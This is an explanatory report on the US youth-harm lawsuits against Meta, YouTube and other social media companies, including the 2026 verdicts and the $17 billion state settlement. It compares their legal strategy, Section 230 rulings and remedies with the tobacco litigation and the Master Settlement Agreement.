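# Youth-harm lawsuits against social media companies as a model for holding AI companies liable

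## What did the social media lawsuits borrow from the tobacco lawsuits?

Since 2022, families, school districts and state governments in the United States have filed thousands of lawsuits against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. They accuse the companies of building products that addict children and teenagers, and of hiding what they knew about the harm. In March 2026, two juries found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. That August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion.

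The social media lawsuits take much of their method from the 1990s lawsuits against cigarette makers. In both, public bodies sue as well as the people who were hurt. The claims focus more on what the company did and said than on what the user chose. Much of the evidence comes from internal company documents. The plaintiffs want the court both to make the company pay and to change how it behaves.

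### The tobacco cases

Smokers who sued on their own almost always lost. Between the mid-1950s and the late 1980s, 300 to 800 of them filed injury suits against the big cigarette makers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tobacco Litigation Trials*. Fewer than 30 got a trial, and appeals courts reversed the few wins. Justia's *Tobacco Lawsuits Alleging Product Defects* describes two defenses the companies relied on. On causation, they argued that the link between smoking and cancer was not direct enough to prove that cigarettes had made the plaintiff ill. They also argued assumption of risk, meaning that smokers had accepted the danger when they chose to smoke. This second defense got stronger as the science improved and the public learned more about the risk, because smokers found it harder to plead ignorance. Grady Carter was the first smoker to win a verdict and collect the money. A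 jury awarded him $750,000 in 1996 and the company paid in 2001, according to HHS's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*, an appendix to a surgeon general's report.

In May 1994 Mississippi found a way around both defenses by suing for its own losses. Its attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, sought the money the state had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The state had not chosen to smoke, and it could try to show its losses across thousands of patients without proving what had caused any one tumor. Hering (2018), in *Tobacco*, a chapter for the National Association of Attorneys General, lists Mississippi's other accusations: that the companies knew nicotine was addictive, could have developed a safer cigarette but did not, aimed their advertising at minors among others, and conspired to hide the danger. The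 later complaint against Meta is close to this, with infinite scroll in place of nicotine.

Minnesota sued in August 1994 and added a claim of consumer fraud. Hering reports that forty states had sued by the summer of 1997. That June, the states and the companies agreed on a national deal worth an estimated $368 billion over 25 years. It would have shielded the industry from class actions and capped what it paid to individuals each year. The deal needed an act of Congress. Lawmakers raised the price to $516 billion, took out the immunity, and failed to pass the bill.

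Minnesota's 1998 settlement also required the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a review of tobacco control, these showed that the industry had concealed how harmful smoking was and had misled governments, the media and its customers. Later plaintiffs used the documents as evidence.

The states then settled without Congress. The Master Settlement Agreement took effect on November 23, 1998, between the four largest US cigarette makers (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) and 46 states, along with the District of Columbia and five territories. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled on their own. The main terms were these:

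- **Payments.** The companies pay the states every year, with no end date. The Prevent Coalition puts the minimum at $206 billion over the first 25 years. States may spend the money on anything.
- **Marketing.** The companies may not target young people, use cartoons, advertise on billboards or public transit, or pay to have cigarettes shown in films. Each may sponsor one event a year under a brand name.
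- **Documents.** The companies had to put the documents from smoking lawsuits on a searchable public website, at their own expense, until June 2010. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps the collection.
- **Release.** The states gave up past and future claims for the cost of smoking-related illness. Individual smokers kept theirs, as the Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* notes.

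The drop in youth smoking makes the agreement an appealing model. Regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement* by the National Association of Attorneys General, which helps enforce the agreement. But cigarette taxes and indoor smoking bans also spread over those years, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the settlement.

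The economists Viscusi and Hersch criticized the tobacco settlement because its payments worked like a tax on each pack and it also imposed sweeping marketing rules. A group of state lawyers and four companies had in effect created both without a vote by any legislature. The same criticism applies to any later settlement that copies this one.

### From the Facebook Files to the 2023 suit

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series of articles based on leaked internal documents. The articles reported that Meta, then called Facebook, knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls. Another internal document the newspaper published that year described young users as "a valuable but untapped audience."

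Most of the cigarette makers' documents came out because states had sued, whereas the leak of Meta's documents came first and prompted states to act. On November 18, 2021, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from eight states announced a nationwide investigation of Instagram. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact* (2021) identifies the main target as the techniques Meta used to get young people to open the app more often and stay longer. Tennessee's attorney general, Herbert Slatery, cited "Meta's own documents" as the reason for acting.

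The states investigated for nearly two years and gathered more internal material, much of which they at first had to file under seal. They sued on October 24, 2023. The joint federal complaint (below, the "2023 multistate suit") makes three kinds of accusation.

The states named five features: recommendation algorithms that they called "dopamine-manipulating," infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay, push notifications, and posts that disappear after a short time. Utah, which sued separately in its own courts, made the same argument in its *Utah v. Meta Unredacted Public Complaint* (2024) and compared some of these features to the psychological tactics of slot machine designers.

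The social media lawsuits also borrowed the charge of deception. According to the states, Meta told the public that its platforms were safe and supported young people's well-being, while its advertising business depended on keeping young people there as long as possible. The charge has the same advantage it had against cigarette makers, because written records can show what the company knew and what it said.

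The last accusation has no counterpart in the tobacco lawsuits. The states alleged that Meta broke a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), by routinely collecting data on users under 13 whose parents had not agreed to it. WSGR Data Advisor's *Coalition of States Sues Meta for Alleged Harms to Children and Teens* (2023) lists this claim as Count I of the complaint, followed by 53 counts under state law. The states do not have to show that anyone became addicted or ill to prove a COPPA violation, so the claim is a useful fallback if the scientific evidence of harm proves weak.

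The states asked for money and a court order. By the time of trial, according to *Meta faces 29 states in the biggest youth social media trial yet* (Stanciuc, 2026), they wanted the order to include age limits, caps on how long young people could spend in the apps, a ban on infinite scroll and nonstop notifications, a recommendation algorithm that puts well-being ahead of engagement, and the deletion of AI models that Meta had trained on children's data. These demands would change the product itself, whereas the tobacco agreement mostly restricted how companies advertised theirs.

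News reports give different numbers for the states involved because they count different things. The figure of 42 includes everyone who sued Meta on October 24, 2023. The California Attorney General listed 33 states in a joint federal suit, Florida in its own federal suit, and seven states plus the District of Columbia in their local courts. The figure of 29 includes only the states in the joint suit when it reached trial in August 2026. It leaves out the nine that sued separately and four states that were in the joint suit in 2023. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) does not explain why those four are missing. The August trial, held in Oakland, covered the claims of only four of the 29 states, and the rest were due later.

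### How the cases fit together

The 2023 multistate suit is part of a much larger federal proceeding called a multidistrict litigation, or MDL. When similar suits are filed in different federal courts, a panel of judges can send them to one judge for pretrial work. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (October 6, 2022) created MDL 3047 from 28 suits in 17 districts, with 56 related suits already waiting, and sent them to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in the Northern District of California.

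Meta wanted the cases combined, but in a different court. TikTok, Snap and YouTube objected to being included, arguing that their platforms work differently from one another, so the facts of each case would matter more than what the cases shared. The panel disagreed, partly because plaintiffs blamed several apps for a single injury. Meta itself had argued that many of the teenagers used several platforms over the same period.

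One judge now rules once on the motions to dismiss and on which expert witnesses may testify, and the companies hand over their documents once. The transfer covers only pretrial work, and each case returns to its home court for trial unless the parties agree otherwise. The states had filed their joint suit in Northern California, where the pretrial work is handled, so it did not need to be transferred.

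With thousands of cases waiting, the courts start with bellwether trials, which are test trials of one or a few cases that both sides use to estimate what the rest are worth. The plaintiff in the first bellwether trial in MDL 3047, set for June 2026, was a Kentucky school district.

Three kinds of plaintiff share the proceeding, and they have to prove different things.

The **individual plaintiffs** are thousands of young users and their families, who mostly bring two claims. A design claim holds that the way a product is built, rather than the content it carries, caused the harm. For example, a parent might argue that autoplay kept a 12-year-old awake until three in the morning, whatever the videos were about. A failure-to-warn claim holds that a company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users, as when its researchers link an app to eating disorders and the company puts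 no warning in the app. Under either claim, plaintiffs seek damages and must show that the product contributed to the particular user's injury. Individual smokers faced the same problem of proving causation when they sued tobacco companies, and they kept losing.

More than a thousand **school districts** say the platforms hurt their students and make it harder to teach. One of their legal theories is public nuisance, which means conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public. A court can order the defendant to fund or carry out repairs, known as abatement. A district might ask the companies to pay for school counselors, for example. It has to connect the platforms to its own burden as well as to its students' distress. Districts also want the products changed. Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that Lexi Hazam,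 one of their lead lawyers, is targeting push notifications and pressing for better age checks and parental controls. Of the three groups, the districts most resemble Mississippi in 1994 because they are public bodies trying to recover money they spent as a result of someone else's product.

The states borrowed more from Minnesota's fraud theory in the tobacco lawsuits than from Mississippi's claim for medical costs. They rely mainly on consumer protection claims, which allege that a company deceived the public or traded unfairly. A state generally does not have to prove that any given child fell ill, and the usual punishment is a civil penalty for each violation. If Meta falsely called Instagram safe, a state might count every teenager who used it as a separate violation, so the penalties can add up to enormous sums. Meta put its possible exposure at $1.4 trillion, though legal experts told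 Ortutay that such a figure was unlikely, if not impossible. When a state settles, it often asks for a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. If the company promises to silence notifications during school hours and then turns them back on, the state can return to the same judge without starting a new lawsuit.

The California coordinated cases are a separate group in Los Angeles state court. They make much the same arguments against the same companies, but a state judge manages them, and they can go to trial there without first returning to courts around the country. Neither court's rulings bind the other, so plaintiffs have two chances to establish the same theory. Some plaintiffs have moved between the two. According to Law360's *In re* case page, New York City withdrew from the California cases in October 2025 and filed a largely identical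 suit in federal court. The suits that states filed in their own courts belong to neither group. Neither does the suit by New Mexico, which was not among the 42 and won one of the two verdicts of March 2026.

### Where the comparison is weakest

One difference between cigarettes and social media that gave social media companies a good argument from the start is dose. Nobody in the tobacco cases had to work out how much smoking was safe, and even the "light" cigarettes that companies sold as less risky turned out to be no safer. But many teenagers use Instagram to talk to their friends and come to no harm, so plaintiffs have to show that particular features, or a particular amount of use, made an ordinary activity harmful. Accordingly, they ask for limits on time and notifications rather than for teenagers to quit.

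Causation is also harder to prove than in the tobacco cases, because depression has many more common causes than lung cancer does. After the Los Angeles verdict, a Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app. Cigarette makers said something similar about cancer for decades, and they were wrong. That history is a reason to distrust the argument when a defendant makes it, but it is not evidence that Meta's version is false.

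The payments also differ in their effect on use. The tobacco payments raised the price of a pack, which the National Association of Attorneys General lists first among the ways the agreement reduces smoking. Instagram is free, so a payment of any size by Meta does not make it more expensive for a 14-year-old to use. Any effect on young users has to come from the changes to the product.

The most serious legal difference from the tobacco lawsuits is that a social media feed, unlike a cigarette, consists almost entirely of other people's speech. Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, bars treating an online service as the publisher of content supplied by someone else. If a stranger defames you on Facebook, you can sue the stranger but not Facebook. The First Amendment provides further protection. The plaintiffs therefore emphasized design. They needed courts to accept that an endless feed is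 something Meta built, separate from the posts that fill it, a distinction courts had never had to make in a cigarette case.

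## How did the claims get past the internet companies' legal protections, and what did juries decide?

The plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over how the companies built their apps and what they told the public about them, which users had no part in. If a mother sues because Instagram showed her daughter a stranger's video about extreme dieting, she will probably lose because her claim treats Instagram as the video's publisher. She has a better chance if she sues because Instagram let her daughter sign up at age 10 without a real age check, or because Meta called the app safe when its own researchers had found otherwise.

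The companies replied that this split is artificial because people scroll to see content. Courts have accepted that argument for some features and rejected it for others, and they disagree about which.

### The federal ruling, feature by feature

The first major federal ruling was the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), which Judge Gonzalez Rogers issued in MDL 3047 that November. The companies argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred all of the individual plaintiffs' claims, while the plaintiffs argued that Section 230 barred none of them. She criticized both sides for their "all or nothing" approach and assessed the platforms' features one at a time.

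For each feature, she asked whether the company could fix the alleged defect without changing how it published users' content. The question comes from earlier cases such as *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and young people died in a crash after driving over 100 miles an hour with the filter open. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let their parents sue because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anyone's posts.

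| Feature | Could plaintiffs sue over the design? | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak parental controls | Yes | A company can alert parents without changing any post |
| Weak age checks | Yes | A company can use a child's age to notify a parent |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | Yes | Easier deletion does not affect what the company publishes |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Yes | The user chooses to see less, and the company can still publish everything |
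| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Yes | The company supplies the filter, and the altered image can harm a child who never posts it |
| Endless feeds and autoplay | No | Ending the feed means publishing less of other people's content |
| No default time limits | No | Same reason |
| No blocks at night or during school | No | Same reason |
| Recommendation algorithms | No | Deciding what to show to whom is a publisher's job |
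| Suggesting children's accounts to adult strangers | No | A profile is user content, and recommending it is publishing |
| Notifications timed to be addictive | No | Section 230 covers alerts about users' posts, and the First Amendment covers the company's own alerts |

Some of these distinctions are narrow. Plaintiffs could sue over Instagram's failure to let teenagers set their own one-hour limit, but not over its failure to set that limit for them. The judge was inconsistent on this point, because a later passage of her order lists default time limits among the defect claims that survived.

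The plaintiffs argued that their claims about the algorithms targeted the software's purpose, which was to keep children watching, whatever the videos were about. Gonzalez Rogers replied that this argument would strip protection from any website that makes money by holding people's interest.

The failure-to-warn claims brought the barred features back into the case. The judge reasoned that a duty to warn comes from what a company knows about a danger, and that the company can meet it without changing what it publishes. A family could therefore sue Meta for never telling them what an endless feed can do to a child, even though they could not sue over the endless feed itself. The companies had not argued separately that Section 230 covers warnings, which makes this part of the ruling less useful as a precedent.

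These rulings determined only what the plaintiffs could try to prove, because a judge at this stage assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

### The states, the school districts and Meta's early appeal

In October 2024 Gonzalez Rogers let most of the 2023 multistate suit proceed but limited its scope (*Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She also let part of the school districts' complaint proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). On November 15 she allowed most of the districts' public nuisance claims and dismissed only those from Illinois, New Jersey, Rhode Island and South Carolina, according to Tech Policy Press. The California state court had dismissed school districts' suits in June 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*). The split gave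 public bodies a reason to prefer federal court, where New York City refiled its suit in 2025.

The states' deception claims were the hardest for Meta to block because they concerned Meta's own words. They also let in evidence that might otherwise have been excluded. Before the states' trial, Meta tried to exclude internal studies of risks on its platforms and, citing Section 230, testimony about how it moderated users' posts. The Daily Journal reported that the judge allowed the testimony and ruled that the studies were relevant to whether Meta's statements were false, although she said some examples might be unfairly prejudicial.

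Meta appealed the Section 230 rulings without waiting for a trial. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that companies that lose a Section 230 argument early on must wait until the end of the case to appeal. The court did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers's rulings were correct, and Meta asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Meta settled with the states later in August, but the families and school districts in MDL 3047 still depend on those rulings.

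### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first individual case to reach a jury was in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, known in court papers as K.G.M., was 20 at trial and said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram at a young age. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial for undisclosed sums, according to Huamani (2026).

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who manages the California coordinated cases, took a broader view of design claims than the federal judge, Gonzalez Rogers, who had ruled out the endless feed as a design defect. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl refused to end K.G.M.'s case before trial. Meta argued that Section 230 applied because infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to watch content. Kuhl answered that a feature can itself cause harm, even if it does so by keeping someone watching. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed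 her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. Kuhl left the jury to decide whether these features or the content had caused her injuries.

Meta also said that a warning would have made no difference, since K.G.M. never read Instagram's terms of service. Her expert on warnings replied that warnings should be large and prominently placed. Her mother testified that she had learned of the dangers from the television program *60 Minutes* and would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

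Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified at the trial. Meta's lawyers blamed K.G.M.'s troubles on a difficult home life. Cigarette makers had beaten individual smokers with similar arguments about causation. The jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent, whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, and whether the company had failed to warn users. They did not have to find that the apps were the only cause of her depression and anxiety.

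On March 25, 2026, jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for negligent design and failure to warn. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70% of it to Meta and 30% to YouTube. KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reports that they also found the companies had acted with malice, which opened a separate phase on punitive damages. That phase added another $3 million, bringing the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google, which owns YouTube. These sums were small for both companies, but thousands of similar claims were pending.

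Kuhl upheld the verdict on June 9. On Section 230, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared," according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She made a similar finding about YouTube. She upheld the punitive damages because the evidence showed a "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety, as K.G.M.'s lawyers quote the ruling in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).

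The First Amendment argument rested on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about state laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a company that compiles and curates other people's speech into a product of its own. Meta said this protection covers how it arranges a feed. Kuhl had already rejected that argument in January and November 2025, as she noted in June. In her view, endless scroll is unlike an editor's choice of what to include because it affects how people use the app whatever the posts contain. The *Moody* majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior, so the decision does not settle the matter.

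Critics think Kuhl let the plaintiffs evade the law by relabeling speech as a product. Goldman, a law professor, had already said he "vigorously" disagreed with both courts' 2023 rulings. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that the lawyers won the verdict by treating Instagram and YouTube as defective goods instead of services that carry protected expression. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Treating Speech as a Bug, Not a Feature* warns that the verdicts weaken the protections that let companies host and organize speech without crushing liability.

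The plaintiffs reply that almost any injury on a social media app involves some content, so the critics' rule would protect every design decision a company makes. Kuhl agreed, citing earlier rulings that Section 230 does not apply just because the harm would not have happened without other people's posts. This reply is convincing for some features, such as notifications, because one sent at two in the morning wakes a child whatever it says. It is much weaker for recommendation algorithms, which exist to choose one post over another.

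Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, and YouTube also appealed, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026). The main issue is likely to be whether infinite scroll and autoplay fall outside Section 230.

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico won a much larger sum without proving that Instagram had made any particular child ill. Its first trial covered only its consumer protection claim, which accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks on its platforms. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. On March 24, 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, the jurors agreed on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged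 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024.

A second trial, in May, had no jury. Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, and he ruled that it had in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He relied heavily on Meta's internal documents:

- A 2018 report described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like."
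- A June 2019 document reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.
- A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" noted that teenagers' brains are still developing judgment and foresight, which makes them "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward.
- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic use in a given week.

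Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because the state was suing over design. No New Mexico precedent bound him, so he looked elsewhere, including to a 2025 ruling in which Nevada's highest court let a similar claim against TikTok proceed.

Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but may not shut it down. The judge used the comparison against Meta, writing that the pollution was the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children, and that it had spread to the state's schools, hospitals and police.

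On August 6, Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). Biedscheid cut the proposed program from 15 years to five because a longer one would pay for harms that do not yet exist, and reduced the sum further because other companies share the blame.

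He also ordered changes to the apps for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts by default, and limit each young user to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. But he did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, even though he had found that they encourage addictive use. Restricting them would affect how Meta presents content, which raised problems under Section 230 and the First Amendment, and would put Meta at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't face the same limits.

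Biedscheid's order is hard to reconcile with the 2023 federal ruling. In that ruling, Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 bars claims over missing default time limits, and that the First Amendment protects a company's timing of its own notifications. Biedscheid imposed a mandatory time limit and a curfew on notifications. Meta has said it will appeal, PBS News reports, and it could cite these conflicts.

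### How good is the evidence of harm?

New Mexico's main statistical witness, Zachary Ward, estimated that 1 in 10 children aged 11 to 17 in the state had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. He attributed 26% of the state's youth depression symptoms to social media. Psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut back in experiments become less lonely and less depressed. Three experts for Meta replied that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes these problems.

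The judge sided with the state. He thought Meta's experts had looked at the evidence too narrowly, and he pointed out that none of them regularly treats patients. Their lack of regular clinical work is a poor reason to discount them, since treating depressed teenagers does not tell a doctor what made them depressed. Ward's estimate also has a serious limitation, because it relies on a 2023 survey and could adjust only for the other causes that the survey recorded. If teenagers turn to their phones because they are depressed, some of the harm Ward attributed to social media was there already.

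Researchers outside the courtroom remain divided over whether social media harms adolescents. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The surgeon general expressed more concern in an advisory that year and singled out features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

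Experiments have not settled which way the effect runs. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them and found an average effect close to zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed very short experiments with longer ones, and that people who stayed off social media for several weeks felt better. Most of the participants were adults or college students, so neither result is much evidence about how social media affects a 13-year-old. An experiment in which one person quits also cannot measure any harm that comes from a whole school being on Instagram.

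The evidence linking smoking to lung cancer is far stronger than the evidence linking social media to depression. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer, and smoking is linked to 80% to 90% of lung cancer deaths. In New Mexico, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Social media could be causing that gap, which would matter a great deal because so many teenagers use these apps, but other differences between the two groups could also produce much of it.

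Courts require less certainty than scientists do. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Biedscheid reasoned that a company can be responsible for making an existing crisis worse, just as someone who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the full injury. In Los Angeles, the companies tried to block testimony from Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who would say that features such as autoplay can cause the kind of harm K.G.M. described. Kuhl let her testify and left the jury to decide how much weight to give her opinion. Another jury could hear the same experts and reach the opposite conclusion.

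### Cases that have not reached a verdict

No jury has yet decided a school district's claim. Breathitt County, the Kentucky district chosen for the first federal bellwether trial, settled before it began. Its case would have tested whether a district can trace its costs to particular apps. Companies can settle to avoid a bad precedent or just the expense of a trial, so the settlement is little evidence of how strong the district's claims were. Tucson's school district is due to go to trial against the companies in January 2027.

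## What remedies has the tobacco model produced?

The largest remedy so far is Meta's settlement with the states, which ended the Oakland trial on August 26, 2026, eight days after it began. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories about $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its main competitors accept similar terms. It also agreed to limit how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal as a consent judgment the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

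Three states did not join the settlement. According to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026), Texas made its own deal for $1 billion, New Mexico had already won in court, and Florida is still suing. Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts." Families and school districts can also continue their own cases under the settlement.

### What changes for teenagers

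The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18, and PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) gives the details:

- **Daily limit.** Teenagers get two hours a day across both apps combined.
- **Night block.** They cannot use the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messaging.
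- **Notifications.** Meta must silence most of them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days.
- **Likes and filters.** Meta must hide like counts by default and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- **Feed and autoplay.** Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and can turn autoplay off.

Only a parent who has linked their account to the teenager's can loosen the time limits. The limits last five years, and most of the other terms last ten. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce many of the changes, so it is too early to know whether they work.

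The two-hour limit has a large gap because it doesn't count messaging or videos of 22 minutes or more. A 15-year-old who has spent two hours on short clips can still watch a 25-minute video, so Meta has a reason to promote longer videos.

The limits also depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Within a year, it must sort users into adults, teenagers and children under 13, who will lose their accounts. If Meta uses an outside company's age check, the check may mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. The targets for Meta's own methods are looser. Meta will treat new users as teenagers if they go two weeks without an age check.

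The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this system requires Meta to collect more data about everyone, including adults. EFF (2026) also notes that the settlement sets no maximum for the opposite error, mistaking an adult for a teenager. Those adults can only appeal. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) addresses part of the privacy concern by stating that users will not have to submit government identification.

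The states' settlement with Meta does not include the ban on infinite scroll that they had wanted at trial. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, lists infinite scroll among the features the deal leaves unchanged in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The personalized feed also remains the default. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University says in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that few users change their default settings, and that users tend to dislike chronological feeds anyway.

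Supporters answer that the deal restricts endless scrolling in other ways. Meta must interrupt teenagers with a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use and with longer pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement With Meta* (2026) describes these pauses as a way to break up endless scrolling. The two-hour cap is probably the stronger reply, because it stops the scrolling however the feed is designed. But it doesn't address the states' original complaint that the scrolling is compulsive, since the feed can be just as compulsive during those two hours.

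### Who checks that Meta complies?

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices choose an independent auditor, whom Meta pays. The auditor can interview staff and inspect raw data and internal documents, except material covered by attorney-client privilege. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to fix it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

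The public will see only a summary of each report. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. The summaries are unlikely to help later plaintiffs as much as the tobacco companies' published documents did.

The settlement also bans misleading statements about teen safety features, but this ban is one of its weaker terms. The auditor does not check compliance with it, and a state needs the support of most of the committee to enforce it, according to PPC Land. The lighter oversight is surprising because deception was at the center of the states' case.

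### Why the reported totals differ

News reports put the maximum at $16.7 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion, depending on what they include.

The lowest figure covers only the ten yearly installments, of which $11.66 billion is guaranteed and $5.02 billion depends on competitors. Meta also owes one-time payments of $75 million for the states' legal costs and $459 million for older claims that it let outsiders, including the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, misuse Facebook users' data. These payments bring the guaranteed total to $12.19 billion and the maximum to $17.21 billion, close to the figures most states announced.

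Meta's own figure is about $18 billion, which Ortutay says apparently includes Texas. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also reaches about $18 billion by adding the two deals.

### The $5 billion that depends on competitors

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app simply move to another. The settlement therefore offers each state more money and stricter limits if it can bring Meta's competitors into line. According to PPC Land, it works as follows:

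1. **Competitors accept the limits.** Snap, TikTok and YouTube must all come under time limits equivalent to the stricter ones Meta would then face. They can do this by settling with the state, by becoming subject to a law, or by adopting the limits voluntarily and having an auditor certify them. They also need age checks as strict as Meta's and at least five years of audits.
2. **Meta tightens its own limits.** The daily limit falls to one hour per app, and the night block grows to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The time limits then last ten years instead of five.
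3. **The largest competitors pay.** Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must owe the state at least as much as Meta's extra payment. States can also meet this condition as a group.
4. **Meta pays the rest.** The state receives its share of the $5 billion. If it has not met the conditions within ten years, Meta keeps the money.

Meta's public summary mentions only TikTok and YouTube, but the signed agreement also includes Snap.

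No known deal meets these conditions. TikTok settled with Alabama in September for at least $100 million, which could grow to $300 million if 40 other attorneys general sign similar deals (Jones, 2026, *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*). TikTok accepted a two-hour daily limit and an overnight curfew for Alabama teenagers. Alabama still needs deals with Snap and YouTube before it can collect Meta's extra payment.

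YouTube has a tentative deal worth about $3 billion with US school districts, The Star's *YouTube nears $3 billion settlement with US school districts over addiction claims* (2026) reports. Snap settled with two private plaintiffs in November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th-Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

The Alabama deal could weaken Meta's obligations. If a state gives one of the three competitors easier terms on time limits, age checks or audits, the state must offer Meta a comparable concession. Keller considers TikTok's commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's, so Meta may have grounds to ask Alabama for a concession.

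### How the money compares with the tobacco settlement

| | Master Settlement Agreement | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Headline amount | $206 billion over the first 25 years | $12.1 billion guaranteed over 10 years, up to $17.1 billion |
| Average per year | $8.2 billion | $1.2 billion, up to $1.7 billion |
| Duration | No end date | Ten installments |
| What sets the payments | Cigarette sales and inflation | A fixed schedule |
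| If competitors stay out | The companies may pay less | Meta keeps about $5 billion |

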